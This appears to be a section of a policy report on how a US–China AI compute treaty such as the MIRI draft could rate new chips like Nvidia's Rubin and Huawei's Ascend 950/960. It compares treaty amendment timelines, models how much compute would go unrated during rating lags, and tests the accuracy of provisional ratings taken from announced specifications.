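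Tacit acceptance speeds up a measure only after a majority has adopted it. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to vote on a charge for ships' carbon emissions, which would have taken effect by tacit acceptance if adopted. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

With only two parties, much of the procedure would be unnecessary. A third of two governments is in practice one government, so either could still block a rating. But under tacit acceptance, a rating would take effect on its date unless Washington or Beijing formally objected, and a government that objected would have to do so openly, perhaps with reasons. That would address slow paperwork and delays that a government doesn't want to admit to, but it wouldn't stop a government that was willing to object.

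### The MIRI draft: no deadline, and an emergency power that leaves out ratings

The MIRI draft would set up a Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, to track chips and run inspections. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee that body. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that the agreement would be easy to change.

The draft's formula rates new chips without a vote, so the two bodies would need to decide only on changes to the formula. Article III lets the technical body propose changes to technical definitions. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In principle, the two governments could approve a new definition the day it is proposed, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision.

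The draft also leaves unclear what happens if a government stays silent. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that they need approval before taking effect. Under Article XIV it "may change" specific definitions, subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands until somebody vetoes it. Beijing could keep an outdated formula under the Article III wording by never putting the proposal on the agenda, whereas under Article XIV it would have to cast a veto. A lawyer could also object that the H100-equivalent is defined in Article II, in the main body of the agreement, and that the draft treats revisions to the main body as amendments, which need consensus.

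If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make some changes immediately. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The draft appears to intend that no government can veto them during the thirty days, but its general clause on vetoes makes no exception for these changes.

The power covers the FLOP thresholds for training runs, the size of a covered chip cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research, but not chip ratings or the definition of the H100-equivalent. The draft also has nothing like the provisional control that the UN drug treaties allow for a substance still under review.

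The Director-General could partly compensate for a chip rating that is too low by lowering the cluster limit. If a new chip did twice the work that its rating implied, the Director-General could not double the rating, but could halve the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible later limit. Owners of the new chip would then be held to the amount of real computing power that the drafters intended. But the lower limit would apply to everyone else too, so a university with twelve ordinary H100s would suddenly have an unmonitored cluster above the limit. It might have to move its chips to a monitored facility under a rule that could lapse before the move took place.

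It would be simpler to add the ratings of individual chip types to the list of things the Director-General may change. But such a change would last only thirty days, which is short compared with the procedures above, and a government that gained from the old rating could wait for the change to expire. A change that lasted longer, or until the Council voted to end it, would be more useful, though both governments might hesitate to give an official that much power over their own chips.

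The missing deadline is odd, because the draft sets many others. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Earlier arms control treaties set similar limits. Under START, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side had five days to report a change in its forces and another 48 hours to send photographs of any new type of missile. Each side also had 15 to 30 days after its notice to exhibit a new variant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications*.

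The 14-day rule may matter more for ratings than anything in Article III. Each transfer needs the technical body's approval first, so the body could refuse to let a new chip leave the factory's warehouse until the body had a rating it trusted. That would give the chip's owner a reason to want the rating finished, although the draft presumes that sales between parties will be approved, and a government could veto a refusal.

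Scher and colleagues note that the chemical weapons treaty has easier rules for technical changes than for amendments, and suggest that their draft could adopt similar language. The treaty's periods would be far too long for chips, since even an unopposed change normally takes nine to twelve months. But its structure is useful because every step has a time limit and there is a default result if nobody objects.

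### Where the months go

The table compares the four procedures. Its Wassenaar figures are based on an assumed proposal date of March 2017. Its figures for the ship index begin when the IMO circulated the amendment, so they leave out the earlier work on the formula.

| Procedure | Formal minimum (months) | Real case | Actual time (months) | Where the time went (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | 9 with normal notice | Novichok agents, 2018–2020 | 20 | evidence 2, consent 11, notice 6; national law up to 8 more |
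| Wassenaar control lists | none; about 9 in practice | computer speed limit, 2017–2018 | 20 (US), 21 (EU) | evidence and consent 9, national law 10 to 12 |
| IMO tacit acceptance | 22 | ship efficiency index, 2010–2013 | 25 | consent 19, of which nearly 12 was the period for objections; notice 6 |
| MIRI draft | 0, with no maximum | none | – | – |

Where the time spent on evidence can be separated from the other stages, it was the shortest, although the ship index had a long technical preparation before the period measured here. Evaluating a chip with published specifications could well take less than the two months the OPCW's Director-General needed, if inspectors could get a sample.

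A chip treaty could cut most of the six-month notice period, which made sense for chemical plants and shipyards because they had to change how they worked. The owner of a newly rated chip would only have to correct a register entry, and a few days should be enough unless the new rating pushed the owner over a limit. National law need not add delay either, if each government passed one statute at the start that made the treaty body's published ratings take effect automatically. Wassenaar's members have no such arrangement, which is why they took most of a year to put an agreed number into their regulations.

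The remaining factor is consent, where a treaty between two governments is at a disadvantage. Russia's objection to the Novichok listing sent the question to a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Russia could delay the listing but had little hope of stopping it, so it had a reason to compromise before November. At the IMO, other members outvoted China. On a council of two governments, neither can outvote the other, so an objection to a rating could last as long as the objecting government wanted.

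## How long a chip could run unrated, and how much computing power that is

The rating lag, the time a chip type spends in service without a final rating, is the length of the rating procedure minus any time the procedure ran before the chip entered service. Drafters could start the procedure at tape-out, announcement, first deployment or general sale. The calculations below use procedures of 2, 6, 12 and 18 months. The OPCW's Director-General took about two months to evaluate the Novichok proposal, and an unopposed chemical listing takes nine to twelve months. Eighteen months is a little less than any of the three completed cases in the previous section took.

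### The lag for Rubin and the 960DT

| Event | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | August 2025 (estimate) | March 2026 (estimate) |
| Announcement | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| First deployment | August 2026 (estimate) | March 2027 (estimate) |
| General sale | November 2026 (estimate) | June 2027 (estimate) |

Rubin's deployment date comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* (2026), which reported that Nvidia shipped the first racks to paying customers in August. Installing them would have taken another few weeks. For the 960DT, the table assumes that Huawei launches at the end of its planned quarter and that the chip takes as long as Rubin did to get from tape-out to deployment. For both chips, the table puts general sale three months after first deployment.

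The next table gives the rating lag in months. A zero means that the rating would be ready before the chip was.

| Length of procedure | Clock starts at tape-out | At announcement | At first deployment | At general sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 months | 0 | 5 (Rubin), 6 (960DT) | 12 | 15 |
| 18 months | 6 | 11 (Rubin), 12 (960DT) | 18 | 21 |

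When a rating procedure starts matters about as much as how long it takes. A 12-month procedure that starts at announcement produces a shorter lag than a 6-month procedure that starts at general sale. A procedure that starts at general sale would never begin for a chip that never goes on sale, like Google's first TPU.

Starting the rating at tape-out gives the best results in theory, but a treaty would have to require makers to declare the date. Announcements are public, though companies often make several. Nvidia gave headline speeds for Rubin in March 2025 and Huawei gave them for the 960 series that September, each about a year and a half before the first deployment in the table. If either figure were enough to start rating the chip, even an 18-month procedure would finish at about the time the chip arrived.

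The unrated period would be longer if the treaty counted test samples as operational use. Nvidia sent customers the first Rubin samples in February 2026, six months before the first commercial shipments. Counting the samples would cut the head start given by the January announcement from seven months to one, so a 12-month procedure would leave Rubin unrated for 11 months instead of 5.

### Why a slow procedure never catches up

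If Nvidia puts a new generation into service every August and each rating takes 18 months from that date, Rubin would get its rating in February 2028. Rubin Ultra, in service since August 2027, would not get its rating until February 2029, six months after Feynman entered service. After August 2026, at least one generation would always be running without a rating, and for half of each year there would be two.

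The same holds for any lag longer than the interval between releases, because the next chip comes out before the last one is rated. The lag is shorter than the rating procedure if the procedure starts before the chip's release. An 18-month procedure that began when Nvidia announced Rubin would leave the chip unrated for 11 months after release. With yearly releases and the same lag, all of Nvidia's chips would have ratings for only one month a year. Huawei plans to release the 960DT and the 960PR about six months apart, and at that pace a lag of more than six months would mean it always had an unrated chip.

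A procedure that took 20 months, as the Novichok listing did, would fail this test for both companies even if it began at announcement. Rubin would get its rating in September 2027, 13 months after deployment. The 960DT would get its rating in May 2028, 14 months after deployment, and by then the 960PR should have been on sale since the summer of 2027.

All this assumes that the raters can work on several chips at once. If two governments negotiated one rating at a time, at 18 months each, they would finish four in six years, while Nvidia alone would release six chips. Each new chip would therefore wait longer than the one before it.

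### From months to computing power

Even a six-month lag in rating chips could matter, because computing power is growing so fast that a large part of the world's total is always only a few months old. If the AI computing power in service doubles every nine months, then half of today's total entered service in the last nine months, and about 21% in the last three.

The share of the stock without a rating follows from this in three steps:

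1. Let the stock double every D months. L months ago it was 2^(−L/D) of its present size.
2. The rest of today's stock, 1 − 2^(−L/D), is what owners have added since then.
3. If new chip types make up a share s of those additions, and the rating lag is L months, then all the new chips added in that time are still unrated.

This gives:

unrated share = s × (1 − 2^(−L/D))

With D at nine months and s at one half, the unrated share is about 10% after 3 months, 19% after 6, 30% after 12 and 38% after 18. It cannot exceed s, because even with an endless lag only the new types are unrated. The early months add the most, so cutting a lag from 6 months to 3 reduces the unrated share by 8 percentage points, slightly more than the 7 points gained by cutting it from 18 months to 12.

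The best current evidence on D comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates sales of AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The nine-month figure is the one used above, but it measures quarterly additions, not the stock. The two grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a while, and it hasn't. According to Epoch AI, additions grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and have slowed since. It estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 while additions grew 2.7 times, so the stock was doubling about every 7.6 months. An older Epoch AI estimate, fitted to sales since 2022, had additions doubling every seven months.

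| Rating lag | D = 9 months (latest) | D = 7.6 months (stock in 2025) | D = 7 months (older estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 6 months | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| 12 months | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| 18 months | 38% | 40% | 42% |

The choice of D changes the result by at most five points. The nine-month figure may be slightly too slow, because Epoch AI calculated it before Nvidia had booked any Rubin sales and suggested that the slowdown might partly be a lull between chip generations.

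Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and September 2025. If sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, the total reached roughly 45 million by September 2026. With an 18-month lag, about 17 million of those would be unrated, about as much computing power as the whole world had a year earlier.

A treaty that capped computing power would change D. Under a strict cap the stock would barely grow, so the formula would give an unrated share close to zero. That share would be too low, because the formula omits retirements, and owners under a cap would have a good reason to replace old chips with new ones. Retirements have been small relative to new sales over the past few years, so omitting them has little effect on the figures here.

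### How fast new chips take over

The formula also assumes that a new chip takes its full share of sales from the first day. In practice, sales start slowly because factories need several quarters to reach full volume. Blackwell is the best test, since Epoch AI's sales estimates cover its first year. The estimates count H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, which for Blackwell gives the same ratio as TPP.

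Blackwell made up 27% of the computing power sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2024, then 48%, 54% and 58% in the next three quarters. Its share over the four quarters combined was 49%, almost exactly the one half assumed above. These figures include Blackwell Ultra, which has the same 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's data and could probably have inherited the earlier chip's rating. The H100's first year was similar. Together with the H800, it supplied about 54% of the computing power added from July 2022 to June 2023, although the true share was somewhat lower because Epoch AI's data for that period cover only Nvidia and Google.

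A constant share of one half is therefore about right for a lag of a year and too high for a short one. After three months Blackwell's share of additions was 27%, and over its first six months it averaged 39%. The table applies both the constant share and Blackwell's rising share to a stock that doubles every nine months. The last column shows Blackwell's actual share of all the computing power sold since 2022, which was higher later in the year because the stock was then doubling about every seven months.

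| Time since first sales | Constant share of one half | Blackwell's ramp, D = 9 months | Blackwell's actual share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| 6 months | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| 9 months | 25% | 23% | 27% |
| 12 months | 30% | 30% | 35% |

A slow start almost halves the unrated share at three months but makes no difference by twelve months. The early quarters have little effect on the later figures because sales are growing and most of the chips in the year-end stock were sold late in the year.

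Rubin seems to be starting more slowly than Blackwell as a share of revenue, even though Nvidia called Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history. In August 2026 the company forecast that Rubin would bring in about 20% of its data center revenue in the quarter to October, or roughly $20 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that sales reached that figure. Nvidia reported total data center revenue of $107.6 billion, more than the forecast implied, so Rubin's share was about 19%. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, but that was about a third of data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A quarter later it was nearly 70% of revenue from computing products.

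Revenue understates a new chip's share of computing power, because new chips usually offer more of it per dollar. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a dollar spent on a Blackwell B200 bought about 1.7 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100. If Rubin improved on Blackwell by the same factor, it supplied about 28% of Nvidia's new computing power in that quarter. Nvidia's chips provide about 60% of the world's computing power, so Rubin's share of all additions would be around 17%, and its share of the stock at the end of October would be 3% or 4%. The formula's 10% is nearly three times as high. Even so, 3.5% of the stock of 45 million H100-equivalents is about 1.6 million, all of which would have gone into service in about three months.

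Some of those chips were probably not running yet, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, and data centers need time to bring them online. This makes the share in service early on slightly lower still.

The unrated share could be higher than these ramps suggest, because the formula's s covers every maker's new chips and Blackwell was only the largest of them. Google sold its first TPU v6e chips in the third quarter of 2024, one quarter before Blackwell's first sales. With a 15-month lag, the unrated chips in September 2025 would have included both, along with several smaller AMD and Google products, and would have made up 48% of the stock. The formula gives 39% for that lag if s is one half and the stock doubles every seven months.

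Buyers might also behave differently under a treaty. Epoch AI's figures come from a market in which nobody gains by choosing an unrated chip. If unrated chips counted for less than their real speed, or for nothing, a government close to its limit would have a reason to buy as many as the factory could supply.

### Huawei's chips and China's total

The unrated share of the world's AI computing power is a poor guide to the unrated share in either of a treaty's two main parties. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A new Huawei chip adds little to the world total, but it could account for most of the computing power China adds in a year.

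Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 50,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2024, then 600,000 in 2025 along with 200,000 of the older 910B. The 2025 total of 800,000 is close to IDC's count of 812,000 Huawei cards. The 910C's share of the computing power Huawei produced rose from about 21% in 2024 to 87% in 2025. Epoch AI spread its yearly estimates evenly over the quarters and warns against taking the error ranges too literally, so the figures can't show how shipments grew from month to month. But they suggest that customers had tens of thousands of 910Cs before Huawei launched its large 910C system in March 2025. A clock starting at that launch would have missed about 38,000 H100-equivalents (50,000 chips at 0.77 each).

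In the first nine months of 2025, the 910C supplied about 73% of the combined computing power of Huawei's chips and Nvidia's China-only H20. Including chips from T-Head and other Chinese makers, and any smuggled Nvidia chips, would lower that figure, so 60% may be a fairer guess for the 910C's share of all the computing power China added. If s is 0.6 and China's stock also doubles every nine months, a 12-month lag would leave 36% of that stock unrated, compared with 30% for the world. China's stock may well be growing at a different rate, though, which would change the result.

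Sales of the 960DT will probably start slowly, because the supernodes meant to hold most of the chips go on sale about two quarters after the chip launches. A 12-month rating procedure that began with the September 2026 announcement would end in September 2027, six months after the launch, and Huawei would probably sell few of the chips for most of those six months.

If the rating slipped by even three months after that, the amount of unrated computing power would rise quickly. Each 960-series chip is worth about one H100-equivalent, based on its published FP8 speed. A single supernode of 4,096 chips is therefore worth about 4,000 H100-equivalents, or 250 times the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters.

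## Provisional ratings from announced specifications: how accurate they would be

A treaty body could shorten the rating lag by issuing a provisional rating as soon as a chipmaker announced a new chip's speeds, then replacing it once inspectors had tested the finished product. The TPP formula allows this because it needs only a speed and a bit length. The provisional rating's accuracy would depend on how closely the chips on sale matched the announcement. For recent Huawei and Nvidia chips, provisional ratings would have been between 9% too low and 18% too high, provided the raters read the announcements correctly, and Nvidia's have been easy to misread.

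### The Ascend 950PR

In September 2025 Xu said every chip in the Ascend 950 series would reach 1 PFLOP/s (1,000 TFLOP/s) in FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s in FP4. Either speed gives a TPP of 8,000, or 0.51 H100-equivalents. Xu said the chips would also support FP16 but gave no speed for it.

Huawei launched the first 950PR product, a plug-in card called the Atlas 350, on March 20, 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* put its FP4 speed at 1.56 PFLOP/s, and Huawei's documents give speeds in all three formats. Huawei also lists a faster 950PR with 32 main cores, compared with 28 in the card.

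| Format | Announced speed (TFLOP/s) | Announced TPP | Atlas 350 speed | Atlas 350 TPP | 32-core speed | 32-core TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,561 | 6,244 | 1,784 | 7,136 |
| FP8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 804 | 6,432 | 919 | 7,352 |
| FP16 | not given | – | 425 | 6,800 | 486 | 7,776 |

The provisional rating of 8,000 would have been 18% too high for the Atlas 350 and 3% too high for the 32-core version. The Atlas 350's speeds were 22% below the announced figure in FP4 and 20% below it in FP8, larger shortfalls than in its rating. Its highest TPP comes from FP16, the format Xu left out, and without FP16 the card would rate only 6,432.

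One of Huawei's sales claims supports the FP16 figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reported the claim that the card's FP4 speed is 2.87 times that of Nvidia's H20. The H20 has no FP4 mode, but 2.87 is the ratio of the two chips' FP16 speeds, 425 and 148 TFLOP/s, and therefore also of their TPPs.

FP16 gives the highest rating because Huawei's figures add the throughput of two kinds of core. "Cube" cores multiply large blocks of numbers, and "vector" cores do most of the other arithmetic. The Atlas 350 gains 379 TFLOP/s between FP16 and FP8, and twice that between FP8 and FP4. These gains are consistent with cube cores that reach 379 TFLOP/s in FP16 and double their speed each time the bit length halves, plus vector cores that add about 46 TFLOP/s in every format. If the parties counted only cube cores, the card's rating would be about 6,060, and the provisional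 rating would be 32% too high.

Huawei said its Ascend 910B was 80 TFLOP/s faster in FP16 than the original 910. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributed only 75% of that gain to better hardware, and the rest appears to come from a change in how Huawei calculated peak speed. The remaining 20 TFLOP/s would add 320 to the chip's TPP, or about 5%.

### One announcement, several chips

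Xu's figures for the 950 series closely match the FP8 and FP4 speeds of the fastest 950DT, which has 36 cube cores. Xu was probably describing the chip with all its working cores enabled. Chipmakers often sell versions with some cores disabled because many chips have manufacturing defects.

With its FP16 speed included, the 36-core version has a TPP of 8,752, so a provisional rating of 8,000 would have been 9% too low. But the two 950DT systems on Huawei's product pages use slower versions. The *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives 31.1 PFLOP/s in FP16 for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 486 TFLOP/s each, for a TPP of 7,776. The *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives 3.40 PFLOP/s for eight chips, the same speed per chip as the Atlas 350. Huawei adds that speeds in tests may differ from these theoretical figures by less than 1%, so inspectors could check them against a tight tolerance.

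A single provisional rating for the series would thus have covered chips that actually rate 6,800, 7,776 and 8,752. The 960 series could vary just as widely. Xu announced 2 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 4 in FP4 for it, again without an FP16 figure. Those speeds give a provisional TPP of 16,000, or 1.01 H100-equivalents. If the finished versions differ from the announcement by the same proportions as the 950's did, they will rate between 0.86 and 1.11 H100-equivalents.

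These errors would be large enough for governments to care about. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. If all of them were Atlas 350s, the provisional rating would count them as about 379,000 H100-equivalents, when they provide 322,000. The Chinese government would want the final rating quickly, because the provisional one would count 57,000 H100-equivalents that China didn't have.

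People can also keep using announced figures after a product launches. Epoch AI, which follows these chips closely, still listed the 950PR at 2 PFLOP/s in FP4 in an analysis it wrote after the Atlas 350 had gone on sale with a rating of 1.56 PFLOP/s.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia's chips have come closer to their announced speeds. In March 2022 Nvidia gave a preliminary figure of 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 for the H100. The final figure was 989, so a provisional rating would have been 1% too high. The difficulties with Nvidia's later chips came from how the figures were labeled.

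In March 2024 Nvidia advertised Blackwell at up to 20 PFLOP/s in FP4. That figure assumed sparse computation, and TPP uses the dense speed, which was half as high. An official who missed the distinction would have rated the chip at 80,000 instead of 40,000. A rating of 40,000 was correct for the GB200 but 11% too high for the B200 in eight-chip servers, which rates 36,000. Nvidia gave a separate total for its eight-chip server on the same day, so a careful official could have rated both correctly from the start.

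Blackwell Ultra's rating would have depended on the number format used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* gave its speeds for a rack of 72 chips, which come to about 5 PFLOP/s per chip in FP8 and 15 in dense FP4. The chip is no faster than Blackwell in FP8, so on that measure alone it could have received the same rating. In FP4, its best format, its TPP is 60,000, which is 50% higher than Blackwell's. Epoch AI lists the B300 version at 13.5 PFLOP/s in FP4, for a TPP of 54,000, probably because it uses the figure for eight-chip servers.

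For Rubin, the same March 2025 article gave full-rack speeds of 3.6 EFLOP/s in FP4, which it described as dense, and 1.2 EFLOP/s in FP8. (It also misprinted the FP4 speeds in petaFLOP/s, making them a thousand times too low.) Dividing by 72 chips gives 50 PFLOP/s in FP4, for a rating of 200,000, and 16.7 PFLOP/s in FP8, for a rating of 133,000. The final rating is 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, rather than 200,000, because the 50 PFLOP/s figure turned out to be sparse.

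At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia gave separate FP4 figures for inference (running finished models) and training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 50 PFLOP/s for inference and 35 for training. In a June datasheet, Nvidia marked the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. A rating body that knew to use the training figure could therefore have had the right number about seven months before the first racks shipped.

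Nvidia also changed what it counted as one chip. Each Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon, and in 2025 Nvidia counted each piece as a GPU, so it called the 72-package rack "NVL144". Xu used that count in September 2025, saying that Huawei's supernode of 8,192 chips would have 56.8 times as many processors as the Nvidia rack. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages and calls the rack "NVL72". An official who had divided the 2025 rack speeds by 144 would have given each Rubin half its proper rating.

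The table applies the formula to the first announced figures. Each error is relative to the rating of the shipped chip.

| Chip | Provisional TPP | TPP as shipped | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,000 | 15,824 | 1% too high |
| Blackwell GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | none |
| Blackwell B200 | 40,000 | 36,000 | 11% too high |
| Blackwell Ultra GB300 | 60,000 | 60,000 | none |
| Blackwell Ultra B300 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 11% too high |
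| Rubin, from its FP8 speed | 133,000 | 140,000 | 5% too low |
| Rubin, with the sparse FP4 speed taken as dense | 200,000 | 140,000 | 43% too high |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores | 8,000 | 6,800 | 18% too high |
| Ascend 950PR or 950DT, 32 cores | 8,000 | 7,776 | 3% too high |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 8,000 | 8,752 | 9% too low |

Most of these errors would disappear if a treaty required chipmakers to fill in a short form at announcement, giving the dense speed of each planned version in every format it supports. Chipmakers that haven't yet decided how many cores to enable could declare the highest number they are considering.

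The MIRI draft also leaves the choice of precision open, which could greatly change Rubin's rating. Rubin runs at 4 PFLOP/s in FP16, or 4.0 times the H100, but its TPP is 8.8 times the H100's. Washington could therefore report less than half the computing power in Rubin chips that Beijing calculated, and the draft would allow both figures.

### Memory and links changed more than speed

A chip's TPP changes if its maker changes the clock speed or the number of active cores, or adds a number format in which the chip does relatively more work. Changes to memory or to the links between chips do not affect TPP, and those specifications changed most.

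| Chip | Specification | Announced | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GB200 | memory | 192 GB | 186 GB |
| Rubin | memory bandwidth | 13 TB/s, later 22 | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin | link bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Rubin in eight-chip servers | memory, all eight chips | 2.3 TB | 2 TB |
| Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | memory | 128 GB | 112 GB |
| Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |
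| Ascend 950DT | memory | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |

Nvidia raised Rubin's announced memory bandwidth and later reduced it. *Another Giant Leap*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported an increase from 13 to 20.5 TB/s. Nvidia then set a target of 22 TB/s, which SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to miss because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the required speed. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the reduction on October 31, about two months after customers received the first racks. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* compared the old and new figures and found that the computing speeds had not changed.

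Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described reports that Nvidia had raised Rubin's power limit from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts and increased its clock speeds. Higher clock speeds normally raise TPP because they speed up every calculation. But Nvidia's June datasheet listed the same FP4 speeds as the January announcement, so a rating based on that announcement would still have been correct.

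Memory does matter for the MIRI draft's separate limit on unmonitored clusters. Nine 950DTs would exceed it at 144 GB each, but it would take 14 at the 96 GB listed on Huawei's product pages. The memory figures make no difference for Rubin, because two of the chips already exceed the computing limit.

A single Rubin Ultra could exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's first figures for its rack work out to about 35 PFLOP/s per chip in FP8, which gives a provisional rating of 17.6. An error of 10% in that rating, about the size of the Blackwell errors, could decide whether an owner may keep one chip outside a monitored facility. Nvidia also announced 1 TB of memory for each chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported tests of versions with as little as 192 GB. Such a chip would be much less useful for many tasks, but its TPP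 would be the same if its computing speed did not change.

### The effect on a country's total

An error in a provisional rating affects only the chips that still depend on it. By the previous section's estimate, a six-month lag leaves 19% of computing power without a final rating. If every provisional rating were 18% too high, as for the Atlas 350, the reported total would be about 3.4% too high (0.19 × 0.18). If every one were 43% too high, as for Rubin, the total would be about 8% too high. Leaving the new chips out would make the total 19% too low, so even provisional ratings this inaccurate are much better than none.

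The errors would not always cancel out across chips, though. A country that bought mostly one model would have little to offset that model's error, and China's purchases of Huawei chips are more concentrated than the world's chip purchases as a whole.

### Why a benchmark rating cannot be ready on announcement

A benchmark rating requires finished chips and working software, and chipmakers usually announce chips before they have samples to lend to outsiders. MLPerf, the industry's standard test suite for AI chips, provides the best evidence of how long after an announcement a benchmark rating becomes possible. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs MLPerf.

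Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own systems and submit the results by a deadline. Other participants check the submissions, and MLCommons publishes them about five or six weeks later. In both 2024 and 2025 it published two rounds of inference results, in spring and late summer, and two of training results, in June and November. A company that misses one inference deadline must wait about six months for the next.

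| Chip | Announced | First MLPerf result | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | March 2022 | September 2022 | 5½ |
| AMD MI300X | June 2023 | August 2024 | 14½ |
| Nvidia Blackwell B200 | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 |
| Google TPU v6e | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3½ |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GB300 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 |

Nvidia and Google entered the early rounds through MLPerf's "preview" category, for systems that customers can't yet buy. The H100 and B200 results appeared one to three months before volume shipments. But AMD first submitted the MI300X almost nine months after its launch, and the first Blackwell Ultra customer had its system about two months before that chip's results came out.

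A company that submits a preview result to MLPerf must enter the system again as an available product by the next round or within 140 days, whichever is later. The new result must be at least as good as the preview, allowing for noise, or MLCommons marks the preview invalid. This stops companies from advertising speeds that the finished product can't reach. Under a treaty, owners would gain from a low score, and the MLPerf rule wouldn't catch a chip that scored low on its first test and higher on its second. A treaty would need the opposite rule, so that a much better second score raised the rating and prompted questions about the first.

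The preview tests can also be narrow. Nvidia's first Blackwell result covered one workload, the language model Llama 2 70B, on a single chip. Nvidia reported up to four times the speed of an H100, but the B200's TPP is 2.3 times the H100's. Part of the difference came from Blackwell's FP4 mode, which the H100 doesn't have. A rating based on that one test would have been about 75% higher than the formula rating.

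### How much software speeds up an old chip

Even a thorough early benchmark would go out of date as software improved. Nvidia's reported MLPerf gains give an idea of the scale:

- The H100 was up to 54% faster in April 2023 than in its first results seven months earlier. The largest gain was in detecting objects in images.
- On GPT-J, a small language model, the H100 became 2.4 times as fast at processing a batch of requests and 2.9 times as fast at answering them as they arrived, between September 2023 and March 2024.
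- The H200 gained up to 27% on Llama 2 70B between March and August 2024.
- A group of 512 H100s became up to 27% faster at training a model the size of GPT-3 in the year to June 2024.

These are Nvidia's best cases, and gains on most workloads were smaller. The GPT-J test was also new in September 2023, so the first software for it was less optimized than usual. But a rating fixed then would have given the H100 about a third of the speed it reached six months later, a far larger error than any in the Ascend or Blackwell provisional ratings.

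If the rating were a multiple of the H100's score, the treaty would also have to say which H100 score to use, because software for the H100 is still improving, though more slowly now that engineers have had four years to tune it. Freezing the H100's score would make every newer chip's rating drift upward as software improved. Retesting the H100 each time would avoid some of this, but a newer chip's rating could then fall because better software had made the H100 faster.

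Very little public benchmark data exists for Huawei's chips. Chinese research institutes entered the original Ascend 910 in MLPerf's training rounds in 2020 and 2021, but the 910B and 910C did not appear in any round through the end of 2025. A treaty body would probably have to run its own tests on borrowed chips, using Huawei's CANN software, which Epoch AI considers far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent. Early scores would therefore probably understate an Ascend chip's performance by more than an Nvidia chip's.

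Xu promised in 2025 that Huawei would make most of CANN open source by the end of that year and publish interfaces to its compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip. Outside testers could then do some of the tuning themselves instead of relying on the version Huawei supplied. They would still depend on Huawei's compiler, where a deliberate slowdown would be hardest to find.

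## What an unrated chip should count as in the meantime

Between a chip's first use and its final rating, a treaty could forbid owners to run it, count it as zero, count it at a high default, accept the maker's declared figure, or apply a formula to its specifications. The choice among these five rules determines which government gains from a late rating and so has a reason to delay it. In the table, the "rival" is the government on the other side of the treaty from the chip's owner.

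| Interim rule | Who gains from delay | What a dishonest party could do | Cost to an honest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip may not run | the rival | dispute ratings to keep the other side's chips idle | idle hardware |
| Counts as zero | the owner | withhold data and buy as many unrated chips as possible | a rival with uncounted computing power |
| High default | the rival | dispute ratings to keep the count high | less room under the limit |
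| Maker's declared figure | the owner, if the figure is too low | declare a low speed | early disclosure |
| Formula | whichever side the error favors | publish misleading specifications, or none | early disclosure and a small error |

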